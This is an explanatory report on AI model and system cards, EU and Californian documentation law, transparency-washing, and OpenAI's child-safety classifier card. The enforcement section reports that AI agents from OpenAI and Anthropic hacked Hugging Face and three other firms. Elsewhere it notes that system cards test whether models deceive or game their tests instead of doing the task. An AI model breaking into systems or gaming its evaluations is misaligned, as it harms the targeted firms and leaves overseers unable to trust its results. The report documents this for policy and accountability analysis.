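The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and policing, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The part of the Act that most resembles a model card, including the duty to document accuracy by group, therefore does not apply yet.

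In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), lawmakers blame late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments for making compliance more burdensome than expected. Three years earlier, Brajovic and colleagues had complained that companies had no practical starting point because the standards were unfinished. The amended Article 11 lets small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, give the required information on a simplified form.

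The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the AI Office can first demand documents, then test the model itself, and finally require changes or withdrawal from the market. Providers that ignore a request, or supply incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

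According to the European Commission's account of the AI Office's enforcement powers, the Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", and it keeps formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists twenty-one companies as full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that its documentation is adequate. Meta had signed none of the code when Christoph wrote in May 2026.

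The Commission's most prominent inquiry concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. The Commission was assessing the two companies' replies on December 6, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could begin that month. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Documents may matter as evidence in this case, but no investigation into missing or misleading documentation had become public by early December.

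### Better documents, or more paperwork

A legal duty to document models ought to help most where developers now write nothing. In *AI Model Cards*, Mehraj, Cao and colleagues read 90 cards for popular models from four websites in April 2025, hoping eventually to automate checks of legal compliance. Only 39 had information on training data, 36 had evaluation results, and 18 covered factors and metrics. The ten cards from Google's Model Garden consistently gave only basic details, whereas Nvidia's were thorough, though no law required it.

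The Act would force some developers to record the missing information about training data. But the sample also includes face detectors and other single-task models, which the rules for general-purpose models don't cover, and open-source models, many of which are exempt. Even where the duty applies, a buyer would see only part of the record and the public would see a summary. The Act could therefore improve the files companies keep without changing the cards on these websites.

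Making documentation compulsory also can't produce information that the template leaves out. A provider could complete every field of the Model Documentation Form accurately without recording a single failure. This is the best evidence for the charge of box-ticking. It applies to the form more than to the Act, because the general duty in Article 53 covers evaluation results, which the AI Office could insist on. Christoph warns that enforcement might produce paperwork that satisfies the law without useful safety information, and notes that the unit overseeing the most advanced models is small. A regulator with few staff will probably find it easier to check whether a form is complete than whether it is accurate.

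The high-risk rules deserve more optimism, because they require the test results that voluntary cards lack and make someone sign for them, but much depends on who checks that systems comply. Brajovic and colleagues expected in 2023 that companies would be able to assess most high-risk systems themselves, with outside assessment only in highly critical fields such as medical technology. They also asked employees affected by new AI systems what would earn their trust. The employees mainly wanted to take part in development, so that they could see for themselves that the system worked. They also wanted understandable reasons for its decisions. Where the system can provide such reasons, the Article 13 instructions must help deployers give them.

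Outsiders will struggle to settle the argument about general-purpose models because they can't compare confidential files with public cards. But they will be able to judge the published training summaries, and customers can say whether the information they receive is useful.

### California's public alternative

California's Senate Bill 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers far fewer models than the EU AI Act, only those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but it requires developers to report to the public. When releasing such a model, a developer must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

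California's law expressly allows a developer to put this information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card, so a model card can satisfy a legal duty there. The EU's Act doesn't expressly provide for this. The Californian duty is narrow, however, because it doesn't cover training data or results by group, and developers may redact material to protect trade secrets or security. The largest developers were already publishing system cards when the law passed, so they could comply by adding to them.

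## System cards for frontier models and the charge of transparency-washing

A system card covers a model together with the filters, monitors and rules around it. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and one for GPT-4 in 2023. According to *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, the researchers Gursoy and Kakadiaris used the same term for a scorecard to audit decision-making systems in public policy. A frontier developer writes the system card for its own product, so the card isn't an audit.

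### From two pages to thirty thousand words

The two model cards of 2019 each described a model with a single job. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes an agent that searches the web, reads the user's files and runs code. Before launch, OpenAI tested the agent for dangerous capabilities in what it calls "Preparedness evaluations". The company's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a monitor that checks each request and each finished picture, and blocks those that break the rules. The 2019 template had no separate section for dangerous-capability tests or for this kind of monitoring.

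Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. The cards contain about 476,000 words, or roughly 33 hours of reading. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, has 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that condenses such documents into trading cards.

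*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared what five developers published about their models in late 2025. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail about the system as a whole, including the model's welfare and whether it games its tests instead of doing the task. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture and safety.

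| Subject | Model card (2019) | Frontier developers' documents, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One or two pages | About 30,700 words for the average system card |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses out of scope | California law now requires intended uses for the largest models |
| Training data | As much as the developer can disclose | From a detailed section (Gemini 3) to a brief list of sources (OpenAI's o3) |
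| Results by group | The core of the card | Not a main subject for any of the five developers |
| Dangerous capabilities | No section | Biological and cyber risks, deception |
| Outside testing | Recommended alongside the card | Sometimes reported in the card, as for GPT-5 |

Results by group have lost the most prominence. Mamirov and colleagues score documentation out of 100 and give only 3 points to tests for fairness and bias, compared with 5 for cyber risk. The one such test they name is BBQ, a set of questions used to check whether a model relies on stereotypes. Disaggregated evaluation would instead show whether the model works worse for some of its users. A voice assistant could do well on BBQ and still misunderstand callers with a regional accent.

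Disclosure about training has also shrunk. Between 2018 and the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's reports became clearer about its models' limitations and uses, but less open about how it developed the models. Its card for the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini lists the public internet, partner organisations, and users or hired trainers as the sources of the training data. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, OpenAI scored zero on disclosure of how it acquired its data.

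### Which models get a card

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said the company had no plans to publish one because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report* (2025). That description may have been fair, but OpenAI alone decided which of its models needed a card. Under California's law, developers no longer make that decision for models above a computing threshold.

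The practice remains uneven. Campsie and colleagues write that Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with an extensive card. Several of the autumn 2026 cards on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page are addenda to earlier ones, such as the GPT-6.1 Terra addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. This avoids repetition, but anyone who wants the full account of the newer model may have to read the older model's 28,000-word card first.

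Two projects score developers on what they disclose. The 2024 edition of the Transparency Index used information from the developers, which gave it depth but required their cooperation. The Atlas uses only public documents. Its software searches for each item on a list, and three language models vote on whether the information is detailed, mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

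xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80% in the Atlas, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest gaps concerned safety. Out of 200 possible points in each category, the 50 models lost 148 for documenting tests of deception, 124 on hallucinations (made-up facts) and 116 on child safety.

xAI's place near the top is odd because its first extensive card came eight months later. This may be because the Atlas gives credit for covering a subject in specific terms, even if the underlying test was poor. It also doesn't check whether what a developer wrote is true. A high score therefore means that a developer has addressed the expected subjects, which is useful to know but is little evidence of safety.

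### The charge and the reply

Transparency-washing means publishing information to look accountable while avoiding scrutiny or limits on one's conduct. Legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute made this charge against technology companies generally, arguing that their emphasis on transparency distracts from their power and how they use it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford had argued earlier that people can see into a system without understanding it or having any power to change it.

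The charge fits system cards in some respects, because the developer picks the tests, words the results and decides what to omit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. They think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework".

Outsiders also struggle to confirm the results that companies do publish. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% were reported without at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test), only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Different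 settings might explain many of these differences, but readers can't check this when the settings are missing. Where both developers and outsiders had reported results, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings and developers had filled in none.

The most serious accusation is that disclosure can substitute for restraint. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* on October 3 that he did so because AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without taking enough care. Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) reports that he told American public radio the company's "culture is broken".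 Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing products and then fixing their faults, as OpenAI habitually does, "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson reportedly complained about the company's pace and culture, not about false statements in its cards. The complaint is good evidence that a company can publish a safety report with every major launch and still take too many risks, in the view of the person who led the writing, but it is not evidence that OpenAI published the reports to distract anyone.

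The best reply to the charge is that people can check a published claim and hold the developer to it. Reuel and colleagues could find conflicting scores only because organisations had published them. Stanford's researchers could likewise judge OpenAI's account of its data because the company had put one in writing. If developers stopped publishing cards, critics would have less to examine and the companies would be no more restrained. But this reply holds only if someone can check the claim and a bad result has consequences for the company.

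### OpenAI's card for detecting child abuse images

A card OpenAI published on November 16, 2026 tests both arguments. It covers a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Online platforms already recognise known images by their digital fingerprints, but they need a classifier to catch new ones. Fewer than five such classifiers are commercially available, and none had a public model card.

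Margaret Mitchell, first author of the 2019 paper, had been pressing for model cards for child-safety tools. In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (April 2026), François, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that safety teams set detection thresholds wrongly or abandoned tools because they couldn't tell how well the tools worked. They blamed the lack of published results on a "tragedy of first movers", in which no company wants to publish imperfect figures while its rivals publish none. They asked for results on photographs and on AI-generated images, and for error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region.

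OpenAI (2026) calls its document for a classifier a model card, and it resembles the 2019 template, with sections on data, intended uses, demographic performance and known limitations. The classifier performs one task, as the 2019 smile detector did, so it is easier to document than a chatbot.

Mitchell also co-wrote the main public assessment, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the card breaks down performance by estimated age, race and sex. The classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, the classifier protects Black children much less than other children.

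The card also covers the trade-off between recall, the share of abusive images that the classifier catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. On images that users had uploaded, the company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first estimate, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52 flags instead of 100 almost doubles the precision. Reviewers would have about half as many images to look at.

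Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common abusive images are. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a test set that is half abusive, about 99% of its flags are correct. On a platform where one image in 10,000 is abusive, a million uploads would produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of flags are correct. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card explains why precision in testing can differ so much from precision on real traffic. A platform that expected the two to match could hire far too few reviewers.

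A safety team can use these figures to choose a threshold, plan how many people it needs and add other safeguards where the classifier is weak. But it can't compare OpenAI's classifier with a rival's, because no rival has published a card.

The card has other gaps. OpenAI acknowledges in it that the classifier does less well on images of the youngest children and that the company hasn't tested it on video. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the results don't show whether skin tone causes the difference. They want OpenAI to investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement.

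Three early partners also reported results. According to fal, its reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, the company said, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit said the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. Each company measured something different, so the figures don't confirm one another.

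The favourable reviews aren't wholly independent. ROOST, which makes free tools for online safety, worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to ROOST's software, and ROOST's founding president, Camille François, co-wrote the assessment with Mitchell. But the number they praise is clearly bad for OpenAI.

For that reason, it is hard to call this card transparency-washing. A company that only wanted to look good would have published the overall detection rate and left out the 61.3%. Critics can now ask for the same figure when the next version appears. The charge is stronger on verification and restraint. Possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so almost nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test, although the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) helped the company with training and evaluation. The card also didn't lead OpenAI to fix the gap before releasing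 the classifier, though release may well have been the right decision, since platforms might otherwise have used something worse or nothing at all.

### Proposed repairs

One proposal is to write each report for a particular reader, which would help make reports shorter and clearer. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that investors, governments, campaigners and researchers make different decisions and can't all get what they need from one document. Benchmark scores may help a customer choose a model but mean little to most investors. Both authors have ties to Partnership on AI, which publishes its own disclosure recommendations. Pushkarna and colleagues made much the same case for Data Cards in 2022.

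Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024), in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, proposed plain descriptions that would equip policymakers to ask follow-up questions. Their example is a public collection of 400 million captioned images that turned out to contain child abuse material. Developers had trained many models on data from the same source, and the models' cards included too little about where the data came from for a policymaker to see the risk. A shorter, clearer card would have helped only if developers had included that information.

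Standard formats for reporting test results are meant to expose omissions and make results easier to compare. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards trace each score to the exact test behind it. For example, they trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" to the advanced section of a particular version of that benchmark. The cards also flag missing settings, show whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, and offer separate views for researchers and policymakers. According to Reuel and colleagues, STREAM, an earlier reporting standard, covers part of what a report should contain but lacks both the underlying test data and a tool for monitoring what developers publish. These formats can reveal omissions, but they can't supply unpublished results or prove that developers reported their results honestly.

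Third-party audits are meant to deal with that last problem. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see confidential information, interview staff and choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. They define four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, would rely less on what the company says. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. The auditors would also examine how a company makes its safety decisions, which comes closest to addressing Robinson's complaint. Even so, an auditor could only report that a company was launching too fast, and the company or a regulator would have to act on the report. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could turn into box-ticking.

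François and colleagues suggest a narrower outside test for child safety classifiers. A trusted body such as NCMEC would keep a set of verified images on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive results by type of image and by group, without handling the images themselves. OpenAI's card also calls for shared, independent benchmarks. If Google and the child safety organisation Thorn, whose classifiers dominate the market, submitted theirs as well, platforms could learn whether a detection rate of 61.3% for images tagged as Black is unusually low or typical.
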